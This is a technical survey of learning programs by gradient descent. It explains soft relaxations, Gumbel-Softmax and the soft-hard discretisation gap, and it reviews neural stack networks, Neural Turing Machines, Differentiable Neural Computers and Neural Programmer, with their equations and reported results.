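# Learning programs by gradient descent: neural Turing machines, differentiable interpreters and the networks that can be turned into code

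## What it means to learn a program by gradient descent

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine carries out step by step, with rules for when to repeat or skip some of them. People usually write programs by hand, but between 2014 and about 2018 several research groups tried to have neural networks learn them from examples, using the same training method that had worked for recognising images and translating text. Some of this work was program induction, which means finding a procedure that reproduces given input-output examples. A network can do this without producing code that anyone can read. Program synthesis means finding explicit program text that meets a specification, which can be a set of examples.

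A neural network is a large formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Gradient descent trains the network by adjusting the weights to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. Calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, which is how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly, relative to the size of the change. Each step moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss (new weight = old weight − η × slope, where η sets the size of the step), and training repeats this thousands or millions of times. The method depends on small changes in the weights producing small changes in the loss.

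A program can't change gradually from one instruction to another. Suppose a single weight selects the instruction "add" when it is positive and "subtract" when it is negative. Moving the weight from 0.8 to 0.7 doesn't change the output, so the slope is zero. The output jumps when the weight crosses zero, so there is no slope at that point. The slope therefore never indicates that "subtract" would fit the examples better. *The Neural Network Pushdown Automaton* (Sun, Giles and colleagues, 1993) stated the requirement, which still holds, that an infinitesimal change in the weights must cause only an infinitesimal change in everything that depends on them. Trying every program in turn avoids this problem but is practical only for very short programs. With nine operations to choose from, there are already about 3.5 billion programs of ten instructions.

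### Where a learned program can reside

Ordinary program text is run by an interpreter, software that reads the text and carries it out on an input. The interpreter has built-in operations, called primitives, such as adding two numbers, comparing them or reading a memory cell. A learner can use these primitives without having to learn them. In many systems from 2014 to 2018, a neural network called the controller replaced the program text and selected which primitive to apply or which memory location to use at each step.

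These arrangements leave the learned program in different places. When a system such as the Neural Turing Machine, a network coupled to a soft memory, learns to sum a list, the procedure is in the controller's weights, and no part of the model corresponds to an instruction "add". If the controller instead picks from named primitives, its choices on a particular input form an execution trace, a record of the steps taken. For the list 4, 1, 7, the trace might be read, add, read, add, read, add, stop. This trace is readable, but it covers only one list, and whether the controller would take the corresponding steps on a list of fifty numbers depends on its weights. One statement covers every input only when the learned object is explicit text, such as "read the next number, add it to the total, repeat until the list ends".

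In *TERPRET*, Gaunt, Kushman and colleagues (2016) criticized earlier neural models because one could understand the programs they learned only by observing how they ran on specific inputs. They proposed instead a differentiable interpreter, which is an interpreter rewritten so that its output changes smoothly with a trainable representation of the program text.

### Replacing a choice by a blend

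Whatever form the program takes, gradient descent needs the same repair, known as a relaxation. In place of choosing one option, the model runs all of them and weights the results. Each option i gets a trainable score θᵢ, and the softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(θᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ/τ)

A small change in any score now shifts every weight a little, and the slope exists everywhere. The old discrete choice is the special case where the weights form a one-hot vector, a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, such as (0, 1, 0) for "take the second option".

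The temperature τ controls how close the weights are to one-hot. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 5 gives nearly uniform weights of roughly 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27. At a temperature of 1 they are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and at 0.25 the leading option has 0.98. Annealing starts training at a high temperature, where many options contribute and receive gradients, then gradually lowers it so that the weights concentrate on one option.

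Soft selection uses a weighted blend of the options. Hard selection takes only the option with the largest weight, written as argmax in papers. Discretisation turns a trained soft model into one that makes only hard selections, which is necessary for extracting code. The soft-hard gap is the accuracy lost in this step.

There is also a way of training on something close to hard choices from the start. The model can draw one option at random, with the weights as probabilities, and run only that one. The draw itself is a jump, however, and gradients do not pass through it. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, dealt with this by building on an older trick. Add an independent random number to the logarithm of each option's probability and pick the largest total. If the random numbers follow a particular bell-like, lopsided distribution, named after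 the statistician Emil Gumbel, each option wins exactly as often as its probability requires. The randomness now comes from outside the trainable scores, and the one remaining jump is "pick the largest", which a softmax can smooth:

yᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

Here gᵢ is the random number for option i. At low temperature each draw y is nearly one-hot, and which option dominates varies from draw to draw. Jang and colleagues found that lowering the temperature makes the samples closer to discrete but the gradients noisier, so in practice they started with a high temperature and gradually lowered it to a small value above zero. They also described a "straight-through" variant, which makes a hard choice when computing the output but uses the slope of the soft version when computing the update. That is not the true slope of the function being run, but it is often good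 enough.

Gumbel-Softmax improved considerably on the older score-function estimator, which makes random choices and raises the probability of those that turn out well. The older method's estimates are correct on average but very noisy. Jang and colleagues used a test in which a network with discrete internal variables had to predict the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half. They reported an error (negative log-likelihood, lower is better) of 59.0 for Gumbel-Softmax and 73.1 for the score-function estimator.

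### A blend with no error and no correct program

Soft selection makes training possible, but it also admits solutions that correspond to no program. A very small case is enough. The inputs are two numbers, x and y, and the task is to return x. The model has three options: x+y, x−y and x. Any child would pick the last. The blended output is

p₁(x+y) + p₂(x−y) + p₃x = x + (p₁ − p₂)y

and this equals x whenever p₁ and p₂ are equal, whatever p₃ happens to be. An even mixture of the two wrong options, with nothing at all on the correct one, returns x on every input. Its loss is zero. Further examples cannot expose it, because there is no input on which it errs. Hard selection then has to take one of the two, and either is wrong by y. With x = 5 and y = 3 the blend gives 5, and the hard choices give 8 or 2.

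Little in gradient descent prevents it from settling on a mixture of x, x+y and x−y instead of selecting x. If training begins with weights of one third each, the loss is zero and the weights don't change. If x+y starts with slightly more weight than x−y, the updates mostly close the gap between them, and the push towards x fades as that gap shrinks. Annealing does not help either, because two equal scores stay equal at every temperature. If x+y and x−y have equal scores that are higher than the score for x, cooling drives their weights towards one half each.

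Sampling one option at a time helps, because every draw of x+y or x−y then produces an error of size y. The average squared error becomes (p₁ + p₂) times the average of y², which reaches zero only when all the weight is on x. Another remedy is to blend probabilities instead of values. If x is 5 and y is 3, the gradient-based version of TerpreT, the system of Gaunt and colleagues, would carry forward 8 and 2, each with probability one half, instead of averaging them into 5. The correct answer, 5, then has probability zero, so the loss is enormous. This rules out the mixture of x+y and x−y, but Gaunt and colleagues still found that training could stall at other mixtures that don't correspond to any program.

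Large networks that blend by value also show a gap between their soft and discretised versions. In a differentiable logic gate network, each unit chooses among the sixteen possible Boolean functions of two inputs (AND, OR and so on), and during training it outputs the weighted average of all sixteen. Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) reported in *Mind the Gap* that discretising such a network could lower accuracy by about 3% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, although the drop on handwritten digits was small. Training with Gumbel noise and hard choices in the forward computation reduced the gap by 98%.

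The gap between a soft network and its discretised version can remain even when every unit puts nearly all its weight on one choice. Gerlach (2026) proved this in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* with an example of 100 units, each choosing between the constants 0 and 1, where the correct total is 1. If every unit puts 99% of its weight on 0 and 1% on 1, the blended total is exactly 1 and the soft network is optimal. Hard selection turns every unit to 0, so the total is 0. With more units, the individual weights can be arbitrarily close to one-hot while the error after discretisation stays the same size. In Gerlach's experiments, introducing hard selection before the end of training usually improved results. On one architecture, fixing all the gates partway through training and then continuing gave 66.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 64.6% when the gates were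 discretised only at the end.

### Networks with stacks, 1989 to 1993

The ambition dates from well before 2014. A recurrent network processes a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a state forward. In 1989 Giles, Sun and colleagues, in *Higher Order Recurrent Networks & Grammatical Inference*, connected one to an external stack, a pile of symbols with access only at the top. They supplied two operations, push and pop, and the network had to learn from a set of legal and illegal strings when to use each. A finite-state machine with a stack is called a pushdown automaton, and it can check whether brackets balance at any depth, which a finite-state machine alone cannot do.

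An ordinary stack pushes or pops whole symbols. The relaxed version made the controller's action a number between −1 and 1, so that an action of 0.6 pushed six tenths of a symbol. Reading also had to be continuous. If 0.9 of the symbol a lies on 0.6 of b, with c underneath, popping 0.9 uncovers b, but popping 0.899 leaves 0.001 of a on top. A device that read only the topmost symbol would return b in the first case and a in the second. The controller therefore always read down to a total depth of one, which gives 0.6 of b and 0.4 of c in the first case, and 0.001 of a, 0.6 of b and 0.399 of c in the second.

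Giles and colleagues trained a network to recognise balanced brackets on fifty strings of at most eight symbols, and it classified every string up to length 20 correctly. They then grouped its internal states into clusters and read off a discrete automaton. Das, Giles and Sun (1992), in *Learning Context-free Grammars*, likewise rounded the network's activations after training and extracted automata that recognise strings of any length. This is the strongest form of length generalisation, which is correct behaviour on inputs longer than any in training.

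In the 1993 report by Sun and colleagues, the soft network failed on some bracket strings of 50 to 100 symbols because small inaccuracies accumulated from step to step. The discretised automaton handled all of those strings correctly. Discretisation therefore improved accuracy, whereas it had reduced accuracy with logic gates. This is probably because the soft stack machine was already close to a correct discrete one, so rounding removed only the noise. A blend that works by cancelling errors, like x+y with x−y, isn't close to any correct discrete machine.

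These languages were tiny, though, and the networks needed hints to learn some of them. Das and colleagues provided a teacher who marked the point in an illegal string after which no continuation could make it legal. Without these hints, none of the three types of network they compared converged on strings with n+m copies of a, then n of b and m of c. Mali, Ororbia and Giles (2019), in *The Neural State Pushdown Automata*, still observed that many recurrent networks without prior knowledge, including some with external memory, failed to converge on languages of this family.

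### Why one would want a network that converts into code

The stack networks are an early example of a decompilable network, one whose learned computation can be converted into an equivalent discrete program, meaning a program that gives the same output as the discretised network on every input. In the early 1990s, researchers extracted programs after training and relied on the network's internal states falling into clusters. Later networks were designed from the start to be converted. For example, *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) introduced Transformer Programs, which can be converted into Python.

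The appeal of learning a program is clearest to someone who has to inspect a network. An ordinary network consists of large arrays of numbers with no variable names or marked steps. Friedman and colleagues argue that reverse-engineering it takes extensive manual work and still yields an incomplete description. One obstacle is that ordinary transformers, the architecture behind most language models, store several features in overlapping directions of the same array. This entanglement substantially hinders the recovery of symbolic expressions, according to *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026). With program text, the inspector can find the branch that handles a given case, halt the program there and look at the variables, and sometimes establish what the program will do on inputs nobody has tried. If the soft-hard gap is large, however, the text describes only the discretised model,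 and reading it may reveal little about the soft network that training produced.

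## Soft memory: the Neural Turing Machine

In a stack, the last item in is the first one out. This suits nested brackets but makes it awkward even to copy a list in its original order. *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) gave a network a memory that it can read and write at any location, as a processor does with a computer's working memory. Each read or write involves every location at once, most of them very slightly, so that the whole system can be trained by gradient descent.

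The memory is a table of N rows, each holding a vector of numbers. In all the experiments it had 128 rows of 20 numbers. At each step the controller receives the next input and what the machine read from memory at the previous step. It produces an output and settings for one or more heads, the parts that read and write memory. Graves and colleagues tried a feedforward controller, which has no state of its own and must store in memory anything it needs later. They also tried an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with gates that help it hold information over many steps. The machine resets the memory before every sequence, so the memory holds only data.

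### Reading and writing

Each head has a weighting w, a list of N non-negative numbers that sum to one. Reading returns the weighted average of the rows:

r = Σᵢ w(i) M(i)

A read with all its weight on row 7 returns row 7 exactly, but a read with its weight split equally between rows 7 and 8 returns their average, which may not resemble anything that was ever stored.

To write, the controller outputs an erase vector e, with entries between 0 and 1, and an add vector a. The machine first wipes each row in proportion to its weight, then adds the new content in the same proportion:

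M(i) ← M(i) × (1 − w(i) e)

M(i) ← M(i) + w(i) a

Suppose an entry contains 0.9, the erase value is 1 and the add value is 0.2. At a weight of 1, the entry becomes 0.2, and the old value is completely replaced. At a weight of 0.5, it becomes 0.55, a mixture of old and new.

### Finding a location

The weighting comes out of a chain of four operations. The chain starts with a content match. The controller outputs a key k, and the machine compares it with every row by cosine similarity K, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. A softmax turns the similarities into weights:

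wᶜ(i) = exp(β K[k, M(i)]) / Σⱼ exp(β K[k, M(j)])

The key strength β works like an inverse temperature. If one row of 128 matches the key perfectly and the rest have similarity 0, the matching row gets about 2% of the weight at β = 1 and over 99% at β = 10. Attention in transformers is very similar to this lookup.

Content matching is little use for reaching "the next row, whatever is in it". An interpolation gate g, between 0 and 1, therefore mixes the content match with the head's weighting from the previous step:

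wᵍ = g wᶜ + (1 − g) wₜ₋₁

With g near 1 the head jumps to the match, and with g near 0 it stays where it was. The controller also outputs a shift weighting s over a few possible moves, such as one row back, no move and one row forward. Applying it spreads each row's weight over the neighbouring rows:

w̃(i) = Σⱼ wᵍ(j) s(i − j)

The rows form a circle, so the row after the last is the first. Finally, sharpening raises every weight to a power γ, which is at least 1, and rescales:

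w(i) = w̃(i)^γ / Σⱼ w̃(j)^γ

Content matching could in principle replace the shift, because a row could store its own address. But Graves and colleagues found that some forms of generalisation depended on the shift being built in, so its designers supplied part of what looks like a learned program.

### How focus blurs

The last operation is there because a softmax never outputs an exact zero. Suppose a head should stay on one row, and the controller gives weight 0.8 to no move and 0.1 to a move in each direction. After one step the head has 0.8 of its weight on the right row. On the next step that row keeps 0.8 × 0.8 and gets back 0.1 × 0.1 from each side, which makes 0.66. The loss continues from there:

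| Steps | Right row, no sharpening | Each adjacent row, no sharpening | Right row, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.96 |

Without sharpening, if the rows held plain bits, a 1 surrounded by 0s would read as 0.49 after four steps and round to 0. Sharpening with γ = 2 squares the weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 to give 0.01, 0.64 and 0.01, and dividing by their sum gives roughly 0.015, 0.97 and 0.015. The next step starts from this cleaner weighting, so the blur doesn't accumulate, and the weight on the correct row settles at about 0.96 for the rest of the sequence. Rounding did something similar for the stack networks, but only after training. Sharpening strengthens whichever row has the largest weight, so it can't correct a head that has already moved to the wrong row.

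### What the machine learned

In the copy task, the network received a sequence of random eight-bit vectors followed by an end marker, then had to reproduce the sequence without further input. Training sequences had 1 to 20 vectors. The Neural Turing Machine learned the task much faster than an LSTM without external memory, although with a feedforward controller it had only 17,162 trainable parameters and the LSTM had about 1.35 million. It also copied sequences of 30 and 50 vectors with very few mistakes, whereas the LSTM deteriorated quickly beyond 20. At 120 vectors, the Neural Turing Machine made a few small errors and one large one, in which it output a vector twice and pushed everything after it back one place. This would happen if a head failed to advance once. Beyond 128 vectors, the memory was full, and new writes wrapped round and overwrote the old ones.

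The repeat copy task added a number that set how many times the machine should output the sequence before emitting an end marker. Training covered up to ten vectors and up to ten repetitions. The machine handled sequences twice as long almost perfectly. When given more repetitions than in training, it still copied fairly accurately but couldn't keep track of how many it had completed, and it emitted the end marker after every repetition beyond the eleventh. Graves and colleagues thought this probably happened because the count was supplied as a single scaled number, which doesn't extend easily past the trained range.

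For associative recall, the machine received a list of two to six items, each made of three six-bit vectors, then one of those items again, and had to output the item that came after it in the list. It reached nearly zero error after about 30,000 training sequences, while the LSTM had not done so after a million. With a feedforward controller, the machine was still nearly perfect on lists of twelve items. The memory plots suggested that the controller stored a compressed summary of each item at its end, later found the queried item's summary by content, and moved to the next row.

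The machine was less successful on a task that required keeping statistics. It had to predict the next bit of a sequence in which each bit's probability depended on the previous five bits, according to a table of 32 probabilities redrawn for each sequence. The best strategy is to count how often each bit has followed each five-bit pattern. The machine seemed to do roughly this and slightly outperformed the LSTM, but it never reached the optimum.

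In priority sort, each input had 20 vectors with random priorities between −1 and 1, and the target was the 16 highest in order. With a feedforward controller, the best performance required eight parallel read and write heads. Graves and colleagues had chosen 16 to see whether the machine would learn heap sort, a standard algorithm that arranges items in a tree. It learned a simpler method, writing each vector to a row whose position was close to a linear function of its priority. Reading the rows in order then gave a sorted list. This works well when the priorities are spread evenly, as they were in training, but would presumably cause problems if many of them were close together.

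### Pseudocode read off a memory trace

To find out how the network copied, Graves and colleagues plotted its read and write weightings during one test sequence. The write head had nearly all its weight on a single row and moved along one row per step. The read head then visited the same rows in the same order, and the vectors it read matched those written. From this they wrote a short program, which amounts to:

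```
go to a start row
until the end marker arrives:
    store the incoming vector in this row
    move forward one row
go back to the start row
repeat:
    output the vector in this row
    move forward one row
```

Graves and colleagues observed that a human programmer would do much the same in a low-level language. The program is a convincing account of that one sequence, but they wrote it after looking at plots, not by a procedure that derived it from the weights, and they introduced it with "We believe". Unlike the automata that Giles and colleagues extracted from their stack network, the program can't run in the network's place. Its line "go back to the start row" stands for a content lookup, and the program doesn't specify how the controller produces the key.

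The program can be checked against the network's behavior. It copies any sequence that fits in memory without error, and none of its lines could duplicate a vector, as the original network did at length 120. Aleš (2018), in *Neural Turing Machines: Convergence of Copy Tasks*, retrained the same architecture and tested it on 10,000 sequences of that length. Only 36 copies were wrong, each by a single bit, and none had a duplicated or missing vector. The program therefore describes this network much better than the original one, so how accurately it describes a network depends on the training run and has to be measured for each one.

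Repeat copy is harder to interpret as a simple program. Graves and colleagues took the plots to show a simple extension of the copy program, a loop that goes through the stored rows as many times as necessary. Aleš tested 20 repetitions, twice the trained maximum. With sequences of 20 vectors, 104 outputs in 10,000 contained an error, compared with 4,418 for sequences of 10 vectors. A loop around the copy program doesn't explain why the shorter sequences failed some forty times as often. The weights must be doing something else that depends on the sequence length and the number of repetitions together.

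Researchers still infer procedures from traces, but they sample inputs more carefully. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) describes trained machines whose controllers move position counters through a stored record of the input. The experimenters logged every move and read on 16 random inputs of length 100. Machines trained to reverse a sequence moved a counter backwards while answering, and machines trained to duplicate one returned a counter to the start and moved it forwards again. In a task called odds first, two machines moved forwards through the input two places at a time, and a third moved backwards two places at a time. Traces can thus distinguish procedures that give the same correct answers, but they only show what the machines did on the recorded inputs.

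### The Differentiable Neural Computer

*Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (Graves, Wayne and colleagues, 2016) replaced the row-by-row shift with a more elaborate system. The Neural Turing Machine did not prevent blocks of data from overwriting one another and had no way to release rows for reuse. It also recorded order only by placing items in adjacent rows, so once the write head jumped elsewhere, a reader could not recover which item came next.

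The new machine, the Differentiable Neural Computer, keeps a usage number between 0 and 1 for every row. Writing to a row raises its usage, and the controller can lower it after a read. To find space, the machine sorts the rows from least to most used and gives each one a weight equal to its unused share multiplied by the usages of all the rows before it. Rows with usages of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 get weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.005. The weights jump when two rows change places in the order, but Graves and colleagues ignored these jumps when computing gradients and reported that they didn't seem to matter.

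For order, the machine maintains an N × N link matrix L, in which L[i, j] is close to 1 if row i was the next one written after row j. Multiplying a read weighting by L moves the focus to whatever was written next, and multiplying by the transpose moves it to whatever was written before:

forward = L w  backward = Lᵀ w

A read head blends these two weightings with a content match.

The main tests used graphs, which are networks of nodes joined by labelled connections. The machine received a graph as a shuffled list of triples (from, to, connection) and then a question about it. It was trained on random graphs of increasing size, then tested without retraining on central London's Underground map and an invented family tree. *Differentiable neural computers* (Wayne and Graves, 2016) gives a typical question: if a passenger starts at Bond Street and goes one stop on the Central line, four on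 the Circle and two on the Jubilee, where do they end up? The answer is Bond Street. The machine was right on 98.8% of these seven-step journeys. An LSTM, after an extensive search for good settings, averaged only 37% on the easiest training lesson. On the family tree, the machine identified relatives four links away, such as a maternal great-uncle, correctly 81.8% of the time.

The machine did much worse at finding the shortest route. It succeeded on 55.3% of four-step routes, even though it could choose only from connections that existed at each station. Following instructions through a stored map is mostly lookup, while finding a route requires search, and the gap between the two scores suggests that the memory helped more with lookup than with search. Training on all the graph tasks also used a curriculum, a sequence of gradually harder lessons, which Graves and colleagues called essential.

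*Improving Differentiable Neural Computers Through Memory Masking, De-allocation, and Link Distribution Sharpness Control* (Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2019) identified faults in each part of the new memory system. A content match compares the key with the whole row, including the part to be retrieved, whose value isn't yet available. Releasing a row lowers its usage number but leaves its contents in place, so later lookups still find the old data. The links also blur, for the same reason that shifts do. The 2016 design had dropped sharpening, and following links repeatedly made the blur exponentially worse. In one trained network, the read head relied a little on forward links at the start of a sequence, then switched to content lookup as the links blurred.

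Csordás and Schmidhuber erased memory rows once they were released and restored sharpening. The modified machine made no errors on a long repeated-copy task that the original could not solve at all, but sharpening made associative recall worse.

### Training trouble and the cost of memory

Reports of unreliable training began almost at once. Zhang, Yu and Zhou (2015), in *Structured Memory for Neural Turing Machines*, found that the original machine often converged with a small memory, "although not always", and struggled with a large one. Graves and colleagues had not released their code, and other people's versions often failed. Collier and Beel (2018), in *Implementing Neural Turing Machines*, examined seven of these versions, and users of three had reported gradients becoming "not a number", the value a computer returns for an undefined result such as zero divided by zero.

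*Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines* (Faria and Candido Junior, 2026) attributes some of these errors to sharpening. If a head spreads its weight evenly over 128 rows, each row has a weight of 2⁻⁷. Raising that to the power 22 gives 2⁻¹⁵⁴, which is too small for standard single-precision arithmetic, so every entry rounds to zero and the rescaling divides zero by zero. Computing with logarithms avoids the problem without changing the mathematics.

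Small choices that the 2014 paper did not specify also mattered a great deal. Collier and Beel compared ways of filling the memory before each sequence. The machine learned to copy when every entry started at 0.000001, but it did not learn in the time allowed when the entries started at random values, as they did in five of the seven public versions. With the constant setting, their machine matched the speed of the published results on three of the original tasks.

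The successor, the Differentiable Neural Computer, had similar problems. In a comparison in *The Kanerva Machine* (2018), only two of six reached the good loss, even with the best settings found by a systematic search. *Robust and Scalable Differentiable Neural Computer for Question Answering* (2018) reports unsatisfying results on new question-answering tasks. In *Modular Neural Computer*, Leon (2026) trained one to find the smallest number in a short list, but it did not work reliably on much longer lists. Leon therefore gave up learning the procedure and set the modules by hand.

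Soft access also requires a lot of computation and storage, because every step involves every row and training needs the state of the memory at each step to compute gradients. Rae, Hunt and colleagues (2016), in *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes*, measured about 30 megabytes of memory use for a Neural Turing Machine with 64 rows over 100 steps, and 29 gigabytes with 64,000 rows. The link matrix of the Differentiable Neural Computer grows even faster, with the square of the number of rows, although Graves and colleagues found that a sparse approximation worked about as well.

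Rae and colleagues addressed this problem by moving part of the way towards hard selection. Each read blends only the few best-matching rows, typically four or eight, and each write goes to the rows just read or to the row that has gone unused longest. With a million rows, a training pass took 7 milliseconds, compared with 12 seconds for the Neural Turing Machine. Although gradients reached only a handful of rows, the sparse machine learned to copy about as well as the dense ones and did better on associative recall and priority sort. After training on recall sequences of up to 10,000 items, it could handle sequences of 200,000. These results suggest that most of the rows in a soft blend contribute very little.

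### A parallel version from 2026

Faria and Candido Junior simplified the design further. Their parallelizable version has no content lookup and no controller state, and its heads move only by shifts that depend on the current input. Because those shifts don't depend on what the machine has read, a computer can calculate the head positions for a whole sequence at once. This made it 3.6 to 18.5 times faster than a standard Neural Turing Machine, with the largest gains on long inputs. To limit blur when the trained machine runs, they set very small shift weights to zero, which is another partial move to hard selection.

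They tested both machines on six tasks, including reversing a string and adding binary numbers, training on inputs of up to 40 symbols and testing on inputs of 41 to 120. On every task, the best of ten training runs of each machine scored 100%. The best transformer score on any task was 65%, and the best LSTM score was 14%. Machines with this kind of memory can therefore generalise to longer inputs, but not every run succeeded. The share of random initialisations that led to a perfect solution was 35% for the standard machine and 55% for the parallel one.

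Both machines trained on the same examples, which showed the intermediate steps of tasks such as modular arithmetic. The parallel machine depends more on those steps because it has no internal state and must write its intermediate results into its output and read them back. Faria and Candido Junior warn that it may struggle when the training examples leave out the steps. A standard Neural Turing Machine can in principle keep intermediate results in its controller and learn from final answers alone.

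## Soft choice among built-in operations: Neural Programmer and Neural Random-Access Machines

A Neural Turing Machine has built-in ways of moving around its memory, but it must learn everything else, including arithmetic. Recurrent networks of the time could not reliably add two binary numbers, even when the sum had fewer than ten bits. In 2015 two teams at Google gave a network a fixed set of built-in operations, such as adding, counting and comparing, so that it only had to learn which one to apply at each step and what to apply it to. *Neural Programmer* (Neelakantan, Le and Sutskever, 2015) used this design to answer questions about tables, and *Neural Random-Access Machines* (Kurach, Andrychowicz and Sutskever, 2015) used it to work with lists and trees stored in a computer's memory. A person can read the sequence of operations that either model selects, but the sequence may not fully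 explain the model's behavior.

### How Neural Programmer selects operations

Neural Programmer receives a question and a table and runs for four steps. At each step it selects one of nine operations and one column. Each training example contains only a question, a table and the final answer, so nobody has to write the correct program.

Three trained parts make the selection. A recurrent network converts the question into a vector q, after a preprocessing step has moved any numbers into a separate list. A second recurrent network keeps a vector h that summarises the operations and columns selected so far. The selector then computes two sets of weights, a over the operations and c over the columns:

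a = softmax(U tanh(Wᵒᵖ [q; h]))

c = softmax(P tanh(Wᶜᵒˡ [q; h]))

Here [q; h] is the vectors q and h joined end to end, the two W matrices are trainable, and tanh maps each number to between −1 and 1. U contains one trainable vector for each operation. P contains one vector for each column, which the model computes from the column's name, so the number of columns can vary from table to table.

Each step passes information to later steps through a row selection r, which has one number between 0 and 1 for each row. Every row starts at 1. Greater and Lesser compare each entry in a column with a number from the question and give its row a 1 if the comparison holds and a 0 if not. The And operation takes the smaller of a row's last two selections, and Count adds up the selections of all the rows. The other operations are Or, Sum, Difference, Assign (which outputs the selected entries of a column)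 and Reset. Reset selects every row again, so the model can also use it to fill unneeded steps in a short program.

During training the model runs every operation on every column and blends the results. The new selection for row i is

rₜ(i) = a(and) andₜ(i) + a(or) orₜ(i) + a(reset) + Σⱼ c(j) [a(greater) G(i, j) + a(lesser) L(i, j)]

where G(i, j) is 1 if the entry in row i and column j is greater than the comparison number, and L(i, j) is 1 if it is smaller. A numerical answer is a similar blend:

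answer = a(count) countₜ + a(difference) diffₜ + Σⱼ c(j) a(sum) sumₜ(j)

The comparison number is a weighted average of the numbers in the question. With equal weights on 17.27 and −19.21, it would be −0.97, which is not in the question. At test time the model uses hard selection for the operation, the column and the comparison number.

### A four-step program

A trained model's program for the question "greater 17.27 A and lesser -19.21 D count" appears in *Adding Gradient Noise Improves Learning for Very Deep Networks* (Neelakantan, Vilnis and colleagues, 2015). The question asks how many rows have more than 17.27 in column A and less than −19.21 in column D. The model selected Greater on column A, Lesser on column D, And, and Count. On a small invented table, the first three steps give these row selections:

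| Row | A | D | 1. Greater, A | 2. Lesser, D | 3. And |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.0 | −55.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 8.0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −3.0 | −30.0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 17.9 | −19.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 61.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lesser compares every row, including those that Greater left out, so the program needs And to combine the two results. Count then adds up the last column and returns 2.

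With soft selection the answer is less exact. Suppose the third step puts 0.9 of its weight on And and 0.1 on Reset. The selections become 1, 0.1, 0.1, 1 and 0.1, which add up to 2.3. If the fourth step puts 0.9 on Count and 0.1 on Reset, which adds nothing to the answer, the output is 0.9 × 2.3 = 2.07. The first error raises the answer and the second lowers it, so they nearly cancel, as x+y and x−y did in the earlier example. But this depends on the size of the table. With 100 rows and two matches, the same weights would give 10.62. Training on tables of many sizes therefore pushes the model towards putting nearly all its weight on And in the third step and Count in the fourth.

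### Results on artificial questions

Neelakantan and colleagues generated their questions and tables from a synthetic grammar. They trained each model on 50,000 examples, using tables with 30 to 100 rows and numbers between −100 and 100, then tested it on tables with 120 rows and numbers between −200 and 200. On tables with one column, the model answered every question correctly, and the researchers inspected its programs and found them correct. With up to ten columns, it scored 99.1%, although 38% of the question patterns in the test had not appeared in training. Nearly all the errors were on questions that needed the Difference operation.

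For comparison, they trained an LSTM on an easier version of the task, with one column of four to seven numbers between −10 and 10. It reached about 80% accuracy, even with a continuous supply of new training examples, and fell to 30% when the range was widened to between −50 and 50 at test time. Neural Programmer scored 100% on this task. It only has to select the "sum" operation, which adds the numbers by ordinary arithmetic, so larger numbers and longer columns don't affect its accuracy.

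These tests used very simple language, however. Most questions used one fixed word for each operation, so selecting an operation was close to translating a word. When several phrases could refer to the same operation, such as "bigger than" and "larger than" for Greater, accuracy on five-column tables fell to 89.0%.

### Real questions about Wikipedia tables

WikiTableQuestions is a much harder test. Pasupat and Liang (2015), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables*, paid online workers to write 22,033 questions about 2,108 tables from Wikipedia. A typical one is "Greece held its last Summer Olympics in which year?" The test tables do not appear in training, so a model has to handle unfamiliar column names. Pasupat and Liang also built a conventional semantic parser, a program that translates sentences into formal queries. It used hand-written rules to generate many candidate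 queries, ranked them with a trained statistical model and ran the top-ranked one. It answered 37.1% of the test questions correctly.

Neelakantan, Le and colleagues (2016), in *Learning a Natural Language Interface with Neural Programmer*, adapted their model to this dataset. They gave it 15 operations, chosen to match the parser's closely. Sum and Difference were gone, and the new ones included selecting rows that match a phrase in the question, finding the largest or smallest entry, and moving to the first, last, previous or next row. Each operation needed a version that works on partly selected rows. For the first selected row, for example, they used

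first(i) = max(0, r(i) − Σⱼ r(j)), summing over the rows j above row i

If the selections are 0, 1 and 1, this gives 0, 1 and 0, as it should. If they are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.6, it gives 0.2, 0.7 and 0.

The training answers were also less informative than in the artificial data. An answer of 3 could be a count or could come from any cell that contains a 3. Neelakantan and colleagues computed the loss mainly from whichever possibility was closest to the model's current output. This makes training possible but also rewards a program that reaches the right answer through the wrong steps.

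A single model trained on about 10,000 examples scored 34.2% on the test questions. Averaging the selection weights of 15 models, which differed only in their random initialisation, raised this to 37.7%, slightly above the parser's 37.1%, without hand-written rules for building queries. Neural networks without built-in operations did far worse, even on an easier subset of the questions. One that generated the answer word by word reached 8.9% on the development questions, and one that pointed to table cells reached 4.0%. Systems built on large language models have since passed 80%, according to a comparison in *TabTracer* (2026). Some, such as the one in *TableRoute* (Wang, Gan and Qi, 2026), still write out a list of table operations for longer tables.

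Soft selection was essential to training. When Neelakantan and colleagues used hard selection and rewarded programs that gave the correct answer, the model failed to learn. Each question had millions of possible programs, so a randomly chosen one would rarely earn a reward. The soft model overfit, scoring 53% on its training questions, about 20 percentage points more than on new ones.

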